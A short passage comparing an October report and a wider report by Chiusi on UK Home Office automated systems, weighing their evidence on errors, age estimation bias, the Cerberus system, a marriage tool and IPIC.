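The October report has stronger evidence about errors than Chiusi does. It covers two tools in detail, and the Home Office's own specialists assessed 203 real summaries from one of them. Chiusi covers many more systems, but much of the important evidence on them comes from earlier work by other organisations. Only age estimation has official test results showing worse performance for particular groups.

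The wider report is mainly useful for showing where the government uses automation. It is weakest on systems such as Cerberus, where Chiusi raises the possibility of racial profiling but has no public evidence to settle the question. The findings on the marriage tool and IPIC deserve more weight because official documents show how these systems select people and why some groups could fare worse.
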